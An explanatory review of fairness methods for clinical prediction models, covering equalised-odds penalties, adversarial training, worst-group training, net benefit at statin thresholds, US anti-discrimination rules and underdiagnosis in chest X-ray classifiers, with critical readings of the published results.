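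Differences between hospitals were much larger than any effect of the adversary. With the same threshold, the FPR was about 18% at Bedfordshire and between 33% and 37% at Portsmouth. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues pooled the data and trained an adversary to predict the hospital instead of ethnicity. The spread of TPR across hospitals fell from 0.020 to 0.017 and the spread of FPR from 0.053 to 0.048, and the AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902.

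They described their work as the first published use of adversarial training against bias in a clinical setting, but others had tried it before. According to a May 2026 review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Pfohl and others used adversarial training in a model of heart disease risk. It brought the score distributions of women and men closer together but had a negligible effect for race.

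The COVID-19 model is a reasonable test of equalised odds because it covers both error rates. The results don't report calibration, but that matters less here because the hospitals sorted patients into categories and didn't act on exact probabilities. Where doctors use the probabilities, as they do for many chronic diseases, an unchanged AUC would not be enough without calibration results.

### Kidney failure in primary care

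Nakamoto and colleagues reported a larger improvement in a December 2025 paper, revised in October 2026. They applied the signed penalty described earlier to US primary care records of 67,901 patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. A logistic regression used data from 2017 and 2018 to predict who would develop end-stage kidney disease in 2019. About 4% (2,817 patients) did. End-stage disease requires dialysis or a transplant, but earlier treatment can delay its onset.

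The model flagged patients with an estimated risk above 15%. Race and ethnicity were not inputs and entered only through the penalty, which compared Black, Hispanic non-white and Asian patients with white patients and had a separate weight for each group. The penalty applied only to the TPR, on the grounds that a missed case does much more harm here than a false alarm.

Their random search for weights used different ways of scoring accuracy against fairness, and produced four sets of results for the penalised models. Each gap in the table is the TPR for white patients minus the TPR for the group. The last column is an estimate based on the published gaps, the overall TPR and the number of patients in each group who developed the disease.

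| Model | Accuracy | Overall TPR | Gap: Black, Hispanic non-white, Asian | Approximate TPR for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Penalty, first set of weights | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Penalty, second set | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Penalty, third set | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Penalty, fourth set | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.00 | 0.32 |

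In the first set, which is the main result, the average gap, weighted by group size, fell from 0.07 to 0.01, and the overall true positive rate (TPR) rose slightly. The estimated TPR for white patients fell by only about one percentage point, so there was almost no levelling down. A gap of 0.10 remained for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample and so had little influence on the weighted average.

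The second set of weights cut that gap to 0.04, but the model found no more of the Asian patients who developed the disease than it had with the first set. The gap shrank because the model missed more people in the other groups, about 170 more overall than with no penalty. With the third set, it missed about 310 more and found fewer Asian patients than with the first. Only with the fourth set did it find more of them, perhaps three, and its accuracy was five points lower, or about 3,400 extra errors.

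Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in this study because a model that flagged nobody would be 96% accurate, slightly better than the unpenalised model. Missing 310 more cases lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and a small reduction in false alarms can offset that. The search for penalty weights also used accuracy to measure how much the penalty worsened predictions, so it could select weights that made the model miss many more cases.

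The gains for Asian patients are also uncertain. Only 104 of them developed end-stage disease, so narrowing the gap from 0.15 to 0.10 corresponds to about five people.

Another table in the paper gives different baseline TPRs for the unpenalised model: 0.38 for both Black and white patients, 0.40 for Hispanic non-white patients and 0.19 for Asian patients. On those figures, only Asian patients had a lower TPR than white patients. The paper's text doesn't fully match either set of figures. The paper also gives two counts of Hispanic non-white patients, 2,695 and 32,927, and the second is presumably a mistake.

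Nakamoto and colleagues compared their method with the Fairlearn toolkit's implementation of Agarwal and colleagues' reweighting approach. One version of the reweighting approach found at most 14% of cases, and another found 83% but had an accuracy of 0.40. The comparison may be unfair to this approach, because by default it treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, which favours flagging very few people when only 4% of patients have the outcome.

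More complete records might help more than a better penalty. Over half of the patients had no recorded estimate of kidney filtration, the standard measure of how well the kidneys work. The unpenalised model missed more than 60% of cases, and closing every gap between groups would still have left most of them undetected.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because their penalties had different targets. Nakamoto and colleagues penalised only differences between groups in mean score among people who developed the disease, while some of the penalties in the 2020 study by Pfohl and colleagues applied to differences in the whole score distribution, among people with and without the outcome. But Pfohl and colleagues also tested an equal-opportunity penalty on mean scores, which is close to the kidney model's penalty, and it generally lowered performance too.

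How each team reported its results probably matters more. The 2020 study covers the whole range of penalty weights, including very heavy ones, whereas the kidney study reports the weights that a search selected. The studies also use different measures. About 5% of the Stanford patients returned within 30 days, so a model that gave everyone the same low score would be about 95% accurate. If Pfohl and colleagues had reported accuracy instead of the AUC and log loss, much of the damage they found would not have shown up in their results.

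Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024), in *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, modelled survival after bladder removal using records of 16,481 patients, 75% of whom died within five years. They measured fairness with an equalised odds ratio, which is 1 when the TPR and the FPR are the same in every group. Constrained training by the reweighting approach raised the ratio from 0.619 to 0.667, while adjusting the data before training and changing the thresholds afterwards each raised it to 0.750.

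The loss of performance appeared negligible. The main measure, the F1 score, combines TPR and PPV. It stayed at about 0.86 with the first two methods and fell to 0.847 with the third. But predicting that every patient would die within five years would give an F1 score of 0.854 and a perfect equalised odds ratio. The original model nearly did this, predicting death for 83% of the patients who survived.

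The test set also included only 39 Asian patients. About ten were women, and perhaps three of those women survived. Ratios of exactly two thirds and three quarters may well come from a group that small.

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) show that reweighting the training data can look like a success or a failure depending on the metric. They predicted deaths in intensive care in Boston, with a test set of 4,400 stays. Reweighting brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group and kept accuracy and AUC high. But the false positive rates were nearly equal because the reweighted model rarely predicted death. Its typical true positive rate across ethnic groups was between about 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods.

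Results for a broad group can also hide differences within it. One of their models had a TPR of 0.81 for Black patients overall, but 0.94 for Black women insured through Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, and 0.40 for Black women whose insurance was classed as "other". The 0.40 figure comes from only five deaths.

Even measures with the same name can differ. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (August 2026) reports an "EOR" that compares only the groups' true positive rates, while the bladder cancer study's "eOR" also covers false positive rates. A model with equal true positive rates and very unequal false positive rates could score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second.

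The overall record of success is hard to interpret because researchers can choose their own measure of fairness. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies, eight of which tried to reduce racial bias. All eight reported an improvement on the measure their researchers had chosen, but only three of the 12 used more than one measure of fairness. In the two studies that tried a penalty or adversarial training, neither approach reduced bias, and other methods did better.

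Some models show only small differences between groups before any correction. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) used more recent records from the Boston hospital. Without any fairness step, the largest differences between racial groups were 0.011 in AUC and 0.034 in false negative rate. The Stanford readmission model's AUCs differed by 0.14. Because the two models used different data and methods, comparing them doesn't show what causes such gaps, but a hospital should measure the gaps in its own model before adding a penalty.

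### Training for the worst-served group

Some researchers avoid levelling down by not requiring equal error rates. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, trained models to reduce the highest false negative rate among groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender. The training also maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR. Making predictions worse for a well-served group does not improve this combined objective.

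The models predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, using 160,016 visits to an adult hospital in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. The average false negative rate across groups defined by both race and gender fell from 0.142 to 0.125 at the adult hospital and from 0.108 to 0.102 at the children's hospital. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original at both. Treating race and gender separately reduced the adult hospital's rate only to 0.132.

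These improvements are modest, but they include fewer missed cases as well as smaller differences between groups. The main weakness is the recorded outcome, which reflects doctors' admission decisions. At the adult hospital, 39% of visits by white patients and 14% of visits by Black patients ended in admission. If doctors admitted too few Black patients, a model that matched their decisions perfectly would repeat the error.

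*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two strategies for predicting survival after surgery in 418,968 patients with prostate cancer. One model had a penalty on differences in average predicted risk between racial groups. This penalty is closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, because it doesn't depend on which patients died. The other model minimised the loss of the group with the highest loss.

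Each group's score was how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died sooner when members of that group were compared with everyone outside it. For Black patients, the score rose from 67.8% to 69.2% with the penalty and to 69.6% with the worst-group method. For white patients, it fell from 69.9% to 68.9% with the penalty and to 69.3% with the worst-group method.

The effects on calibration varied more. The table gives the average difference between predicted and observed survival.

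| | No method | Penalty | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| White patients | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Asian patients | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The penalty improved calibration for Black patients but worsened it for Hispanic and Asian patients, which is a risk of pulling groups' average predictions together when their survival differs. All three models, with or without a fairness method, were too inaccurate for doctors to safely quote their survival estimates to a patient. Their mean squared error was about 0.29 overall, which is worse than the 0.25 or so from predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone at every point in time.

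## Heart disease risk scores and fixed treatment thresholds

Doctors use a patient's numerical risk estimate to decide whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Until 2026, US guidelines recommended considering a statin for patients with an estimated ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of at least 7.5%, and a stronger dose from 20%. Three studies tested equalised odds on risk scores for this decision. Equalised odds narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups, but largely by distorting the risk estimates, and no group clearly benefited.

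### What a displayed 7.5% means

A fixed threshold treats groups alike only if the score is calibrated in each of them. Suppose a displayed risk of 7.5% corresponds to a true risk of 5% in women and 10% in men. A doctor who follows the guidelines' 7.5% threshold then treats women above a true risk of 5% but men only above 10%, a difference that nobody chose and the doctor can't see. These true risks are the implied thresholds. At 5%, the doctor accepts 19 unnecessary prescriptions for each patient who would have had a heart attack or stroke, compared with nine at 10%.

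The 7.5% threshold was a judgement. In 2013, a committee of US heart specialists compared the number of people doctors had to treat to prevent one heart attack or stroke with the number they had to treat to cause one extra case of diabetes. At a risk of 7.5%, statins prevented more heart attacks and strokes than they caused cases of diabetes. If the committee had counted a case of diabetes as equally bad as a heart attack or stroke, the threshold would have been about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for strong ones.

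A threshold also applies only to the score it was set for. *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (White, 2026) reports that the new US guidelines replace the old risk calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, with PREVENT. They class a ten-year risk of 3% to 5% as borderline, 5% to 10% as intermediate and 10% or more as high. *Dyslipidemia 2026* (Guideline Central, 2026) reports that PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, so a cut-off of 3% on the new score selects about as many adults as 5% on the old. Keeping the old thresholds with the new score would have withheld statins from many people whose actual risk hadn't changed. All three studies used the old thresholds of 7.5% or 20%.

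### Net benefit

Error rates don't show whether a model's decisions help patients on balance. Net benefit does this by putting true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a treatment threshold t of 20%, one true positive is worth four false positives, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive. The original model has 300 true positives and 230 false positives in the invented cohort of 2,000 people, which gives a net benefit of (300 − 230 × 0.25) / 2,000 = 0.121. This is as good as finding about 12 ill patients in every 100 people without any false positives, while flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero.

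| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.038 | 0.205 | 0.121 |
| Equal rates by randomised correction | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
| Equal rates by group thresholds | 0.035 | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| Flag everyone | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The randomised correction lowers net benefit in both groups. In group A, it detects slightly more of the ill patients, but the extra false alarms outweigh the 2.5 extra cases. Using separate thresholds for each group lowers net benefit much less.

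### Adversarial training on Stanford records

*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (Pfohl, Marafino and colleagues, 2019) applied adversarial training to the records of 253,547 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, 5,886 of whom later had a heart attack or stroke. The neural network used more than 71,000 features, each showing only whether a particular item appeared in a patient's record. For example, a feature could show that a patient had taken a cholesterol test, but not the result.

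The study compared an ordinary model with three that were trained against an adversary, one each for race, sex and age group. The adversary for sex nearly equalised the share of cases missed in women and men. At a risk threshold of 7.5%, the ordinary model missed 68% of cases in women and 59% in men, while the model trained against the adversary missed 63% and 64%. The AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.779.

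Equalising odds across racial groups was harder, mainly because nearly 40,000 patients had no recorded race, and this group had an unusually low rate of heart attack and stroke. The adversary mostly pulled that group's scores towards everyone else's, and disturbed the other groups' scores, which had been fairly well aligned. The share of cases missed among Black patients rose from 62% to 69%, but those percentages match 18 and 20 missed cases out of 29, so the change may be due to chance.

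The drawbacks are clearest when comparing age groups, because the oldest patients had seven times the event rate of the youngest. The last column combines the published error rates with the share of each age group that had an event.

| Age | Cases missed, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Approximate exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–54 | 95%, 82% | 0.7%, 5.7% | 39 more false alarms per extra case found |
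| 55–64 | 79%, 75% | 4.1%, 6.2% | 20 more false alarms per extra case found |
| 65–74 | 61%, 67% | 11.5%, 8.8% | 12 fewer false alarms per extra case missed |
| 75 and over | 35%, 61% | 25.1%, 8.1% | 9 fewer false alarms per extra case missed |

A treatment threshold of 7.5% implies that detecting one case is worth about 12.3 false alarms. The model added more false alarms than that for each extra case it detected in younger patients, and avoided fewer than that for each additional case it missed in the oldest. Among patients aged 65 to 74, the benefits and harms roughly balanced. The adversary therefore made the error rates much more equal but left three of the four age groups worse off.

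Pfohl and colleagues considered the damage to calibration minor because the adversary for age raised the mean squared error of the estimates only from 0.0205 to 0.0211. But when so few people have the outcome, this error differs little between models. Giving everyone the average risk would produce an error of about 0.0227, so the adversary removed roughly a quarter of the ordinary model's advantage over that baseline.

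The study also matches the guidelines only loosely. Patients were followed for an average of 3.4 years, and a 7.5% risk over that period is equivalent to about 20% over ten years if the rate stays constant. That helps explain why even the ordinary model missed most cases.

### Recalibration against equalised odds

Members of the same Stanford group next tested equalised odds on true ten-year risks. They pooled six long-running US heart studies, with 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no heart disease and took no statins. The four groups were Black women, Black men, women of all other races, and men of all other races. They trained a logistic regression, then made a second version by recalibrating its scores separately in each group. They trained a third version with a penalty on gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds.

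The table gives the implied thresholds across all groups together.

| | True risk at a displayed 7.5% | True risk at a displayed 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The penalised model compressed the range of scores, overstating low risks and understating high ones. A doctor who reserved strong doses for patients with a displayed risk of at least 20% would have withheld them from people whose true risk was 30% or 40%. Despite these errors, the AUC was 0.822, close to the ordinary model's 0.827, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which compression barely changes.

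In return, the standard deviation of the false positive rate across the four groups fell from 0.094 to 0.054 at the lower threshold. This penalty weight was the best of the four, and the only one that narrowed the gaps in false positive rates at both thresholds while keeping the gaps in false negative rates small.

Recalibration had the opposite effect. It brought the implied threshold close to 7.5% in every group, but the spread in false negative rates at that threshold rose from 0.020 to 0.038. This is expected, because calibration and equalised odds conflict. If a score overstates risk in a low-risk group, the group's false negative rate is artificially low, and correcting the score raises that rate by moving people below the threshold.

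Recalibration was less successful at the 20% threshold. It got the average right, but the implied threshold for Black men rose from about 17% to 27%. The team had only 2,562 people to recalibrate all four groups, few of them at high risk, and the confidence interval for Black men ran from 19% to 40%. Recalibrating by group can make a score worse if the group is small and the score was already nearly right.

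### Penalties, worst-group training and ordinary training

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported the largest comparison in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They used insurance claims for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75, none on statins at the start, to predict heart attack, stroke and fatal coronary disease within ten years. The estimated ten-year rate of these events was 8.3% among Asian patients, 10.4% among Hispanic patients, 11.0% among white patients and 13.6% among Black patients.

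They measured net benefit in events prevented. In trials, each fall of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol cuts the risk by 22%. A moderate statin dose lowers LDL by 43%, and the average patient started at 3.01 mmol/L, so the relative reduction in risk is

1 − 0.78^(3.01 × 0.43) = 27.5%

Treating 100 people with a 7.5% risk therefore prevents about two events. If 7.5% is the right threshold, the burden of treating 100 people must be as bad as two events, because at the threshold benefit and harm are equal. For anyone else,

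net benefit of treating = 0.275 × (true risk − threshold)

This ranks models in the same order as the earlier formula.

In the first experiment, Pfohl and colleagues compared one ordinary model for everybody with four alternatives: a separate model for each group, penalties on gaps in AUC, penalties on gaps in log loss, and training for the worst-served group. They grouped people by race, ethnicity and sex, and by conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. The ordinary model usually had the highest AUC in every group. The penalised and worst-group models were typically much worse, even for the groups they were meant to help.

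Some alternatives achieved slightly higher net benefit in some groups, but only because they happened to be better calibrated near the threshold. After the team adjusted each model's threshold to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training in any group.

The second experiment penalised violations of equalised odds at five weights between 0.01 and 10, using the maximum mean discrepancy penalty from the group's 2020 study. The AUC fell in every racial and ethnic group as the weight increased. At the two lowest weights, the penalty did no harm overall. Calibration improved at these weights because the ordinary model had slightly overstated everyone's risk. At the two highest weights, net benefit clearly fell in every group.

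The heavily penalised scores clustered around the average risk of about 11%. If every score were 11%, a 7.5% threshold would select everyone and a 20% threshold would select no one, and in both cases error rates would be equal across groups. Treating everyone would have a net benefit of about 1.7 events per 100 Black patients, but only 0.2 per 100 Asian patients, whose average risk is barely above the 7.5% threshold.

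Miscalibration caused more of the loss than the lower AUC did, so adjusting the thresholds recovered most of it. But the adjustment also made the error rates unequal again. They varied between groups about as much as under ordinary training, or more.

Pfohl and colleagues also tried penalising differences between groups in the true and false positive rates at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds, using smooth approximations of the flags. This didn't change the overall conclusion that no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training with adjusted thresholds, even though targeting the thresholds doctors use might seem less damaging than matching whole distributions.

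The comparison slightly favoured ordinary training, because the team tuned the size and learning rate of the ordinary networks but fixed those of the penalised ones. Part of the result also follows from how net benefit is defined. With the same threshold for everyone, net benefit is highest when people are treated exactly when their true risk exceeds that threshold, so any penalty that moves decisions away from this rule reduces net benefit. A penalty could still have improved the result if it had produced a more informative score. Someone who thinks ill people in each group have an equal claim to detection could accept these numbers but reject net benefit as the way to judge the models.

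Later evidence suggests that ordinary training is hard to beat, even on net benefit. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, trained models directly on a smooth version of net benefit. They used data on 3,781 people from the Framingham heart study, 630 of whom developed coronary disease within 15 years. With logistic regression at a 10% threshold, direct training gave a net benefit of 0.0948, compared with 0.0967 for ordinary training. Recalibrating the ordinary model near the threshold gave small gains at a 5% threshold and none at 10% or 20%.

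### When one threshold is wrong

The case for a calibrated score and a common threshold is strong for statins, but it depends on three conditions, the first being that treatment helps each group equally. Suppose statins cut risk by 27.5% in one group and by 20% in another, with the same side effects. If 7.5% is the right threshold for the first group, the right threshold for the second is 0.275 × 7.5% / 0.20, or 10.3%. Using 7.5% for both would overtreat the second group, even with a perfectly calibrated score. The remedy is to set each group's threshold according to the treatment's effect in that group, not according to error rates.

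The same arithmetic applies to individuals. On the figures above, treatment would reduce risk by 35% for a patient with an LDL of 4 mmol/L, which lowers the right threshold to about 5.9%. Pfohl and colleagues used the same average reduction for everyone because LDL was almost unrelated to predicted risk in their data.

The second condition is that the records show what would happen without treatment. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 people would have a heart attack if untreated, and a new model flags 80 of them. In the first group, doctors had already prescribed statins to many of the flagged people, which prevented 40 heart attacks. The records for that group show 60 heart attacks, 40 of them in flagged people, so the measured TPR is 67% instead of 80%. The 40 people whose heart attacks were prevented count as false positives. An audit would report a violation of equalised odds, and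 a penalty would change a model that had treated the groups alike.

Alan Mishler, Edward Kennedy and Alexandra Chouldechova proposed counterfactual equalised odds for this situation. It requires equal error rates among people who would have the outcome without treatment, and among those who would not:

decision independent of group, given the outcome without treatment

Nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, so that outcome has to be estimated from similar untreated patients. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. The method then chooses random changes to the model's decisions in each group, much as Hardt and colleagues do, but uses the estimated rates instead of the recorded ones.

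This fixes the measurement, but the conflict with calibration remains if untreated risk differs between groups.

Treatment also distorts calibration, because it changes patients' outcomes. A score fitted to treated patients understates the risk of the people doctors treat most, and may lead doctors to withhold treatment from them. To avoid this, the 2022 study ended each person's follow-up at their first statin prescription and gave more weight to similar people who remained. As a result, about 82% of people had no complete ten-year outcome, and the weighting can't correct for reasons to prescribe that the claims data don't record. The 2019 study excluded people on blood pressure drugs, but its stated exclusions didn't cover people on statins.

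The third condition is enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold. Capacity rarely limits statin treatment, because statins are cheap pills, but it does limit scans and specialist clinics. A hospital short of places has to raise the threshold, and people just above the old one are the first to miss out. If one group has many more people in that range, it bears more of the shortage even though the score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone. Pfohl and colleagues leave that choice to a process that involves patients, since no formula can determine it.

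### Comparing benefit between groups

Comparing net benefit between groups can mislead when illness is more common in one group than in the other. The original model's net benefit is over five times as high in the cohort's group B as in group A, but this does not mean that group B is better off. The difference arises mostly because group B has more patients with the illness to find.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add each group's starting point:

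subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + e × net benefit

The treatment's effectiveness, e, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). A group scores 1 if everyone is well and untreated, and 0 if everyone is ill and untreated. With e = 0.5, group A scores 0.919 and group B scores 0.803. The effectiveness and the threshold can differ between groups, so the measure can handle treatments that help some people more than others.

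The first example is a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention programme, with a threshold of 15% and an effectiveness of 0.58. It used data on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The table gives subgroup net benefit multiplied by 10,000.

| | Nobody referred | Model that uses ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other ethnicities | 9,679 | 9,690 |
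| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 points. A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and removed 32 points of that group's 55-point gain. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues calculated the effect of referring a random 5% of people, which satisfies equalised odds perfectly because the TPR and FPR are 5% in every group. This policy narrowed the gap by 25 points but left both white and Asian people worse off than if nobody had been referred.

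The second example is lung cancer screening with limited capacity. The model would ordinarily select about 4.8% of people for a scan. If a health service can scan only 3%, it can use a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population and a higher one for everyone else. Across the efficient choices, the most deprived fifth could gain up to 4.2 points per 10,000, while the total benefit varied by only 0.8. Helping the worst-off group therefore required little loss of total benefit, though the measure doesn't determine how much loss a service should accept.

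A remaining gap in subgroup net benefit may have causes other than the model. Most of the 373-point gap between white and Asian people comes from different rates of diabetes, which a referral rule can only partly offset. Calculating subgroup net benefit also requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works in each group, and trials often include too few people from minorities to provide one.

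### US rules on clinical tools

US law forbids discrimination through clinical tools but doesn't specify which error rates, if any, must be equal. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to tools that support clinical decisions (§ 92.210), including simple tools that rely on thresholds. The HHS Office for Civil Rights lists algorithms that assess the risk of a severe cardiac event among its examples of covered tools.

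Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected attribute as an input and could discriminate, and to reduce that risk. The HHS Office for Civil Rights letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) suggested measures such as auditing tools in real use, training staff and letting them override a tool, but it required none of these and set no limit on gaps in error rates. The office expected more scrutiny of race than of age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose.

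La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, point out that developers usually can't equalise error rates and PPVs at the same time, and that a patient could plausibly claim that a gap in either is discrimination. They recommend choosing the measure according to which error does more harm, and ask HHS for clearer guidance.

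They also worry that the duties may push hospitals towards tools without protected attributes, because those need less checking. That could backfire, as in the diabetes model, where removing ethnicity took away more than half of what Asian people gained. The general ban also covers tools that discriminate only through features correlated with a protected attribute, but the duty to look for problems doesn't cover them.

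In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation on gender identity, but the provision, Section 92.210, was not among them. HHS confirmed in a June 2026 Federal Register notice that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

The more important change for error rates came in July 2026, when HHS removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. Most complaints about unequal error rates would be disparate impact claims.

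The July rule doesn't repeal § 92.210, and Section 1557 is a separate law from Title VI. But Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so it is now less certain that a racial gap in error rates could breach § 92.210 without evidence of intent. Patients can also sue under Section 1557 themselves, and courts may interpret it differently from HHS.

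## Penalised models for medical images

On images like those used in training, fairness methods can narrow gaps in error rates between groups with little loss of AUC, but they tend to make calibration less equal. The gaps often widen again when a model is used at another hospital. Most research uses chest X-rays, because several hospitals have published very large collections of them.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

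Much of this work responds to a finding by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on about 708,000 X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health. One label, "no finding", means that an X-ray shows no disease. A false positive on this label is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy, which reverses the usual meaning of the FPR.

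In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. They also missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The same groups got fewer false alarms, so the models weren't making more mistakes of every kind.

Similar AUCs can hide this pattern. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used one threshold for all Boston patients.

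| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding": AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ill patients declared healthy | 25% | 19% |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 80% | 75% |
| Fluid around the lungs: AUC | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Patients with fluid detected | 79% | 84% |
| False alarms | 15% | 22% |

On both tasks the model leans towards calling Black patients healthy, even though the groups have nearly the same ROC curve.

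The cause is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that groups in these collections differ in age and health, so we should expect a single threshold to give them different error rates. At Stanford, 21% of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 7% of white women over 40.

They also pointed out that the test labels have the same flaws as the training labels, so a model that repeats doctors' oversights can look fair while a more accurate one looks unfair.

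Glocker and colleagues tested the first explanation by resampling the Boston test set so that racial groups matched in age and disease prevalence. The gap between groups in the share of ill patients declared healthy shrank from six percentage points to about one. This error rate covers only ill people, so the share of healthy people can't by itself change it, and age and the mix of diseases probably account for most of the change. For fluid around the lungs, the gap in detection stayed at five points.

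A model trained at Stanford produced the same 25% and 19% in Boston, which suggests that the gap comes more from the patients tested than from the training data. Patients whose disease is missed may still wait longer for care. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that rates of missed disease should be equal even where prevalence differs.

Larger general-purpose models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of about 20 percentage points in the rate of missed disease between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in the Boston data.

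### Closing the gaps at one hospital

Two large comparisons on the Boston X-rays had different results. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested three equalised-odds penalties, based on gaps in mean score, maximum mean discrepancy and an adversary. At large penalty weights, all three closed the gaps between ethnic groups in both error rates. But the AUC fell sharply, calibration worsened, and no group did better on any measure of performance. Methods aimed at the worst-served group did no better than training on equal numbers of images from each group.

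Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the COVID-19 model, had more success in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays to recognise four labels: no finding, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. They also trained models on Stanford X-rays, skin images and eye images.

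None of their methods penalised error rates directly. ReSample and GroupDRO gave more weight to groups that were under-represented or for which the model performed poorly. DANN and CDANN trained an adversary to predict a patient's group from the network's internal features. A fifth method averaged the network's parameters over training.

With ordinary training, the rate of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The gap was 20 points for an enlarged heart, and GroupDRO and DANN could close it while keeping a similar AUC. Corrections also narrowed the gaps for skin and eye images with little loss of performance.

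The two teams used different measures. Yang and colleagues focused on the rate of missed disease, which a network can equalise across groups without lowering any group's AUC. Equalised odds also requires equal false-alarm rates.

Checking only the true positive rate or only the false positive rate can miss a large gap in the other. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, among patients with pneumonia, a model detected the disease in 205 of 250 men and 200 of 250 women. Among patients without pneumonia, it raised false alarms for 55 of 250 men and 73 of 250 women.

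Even so, the losses that Zhang and colleagues found seem larger than necessary, at least for Black and white patients. Those groups' ROC curves nearly coincide, so separate thresholds could bring both error rates close together with little loss of performance. Training with the penalties evidently produced a much worse solution. Equalising error rates across age groups is harder because the models ranked older patients less accurately, and the lowest ROC curve limits how well a model with equal error rates can perform.

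Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to group thresholds for practical reasons. A threshold estimated from a small group is uncertain, each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and people don't always describe their own race consistently.

Calibration worsened in both comparisons. Among the "no finding" models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. These correlations measure how consistently the gaps moved in opposite directions, not the size of the loss in calibration.

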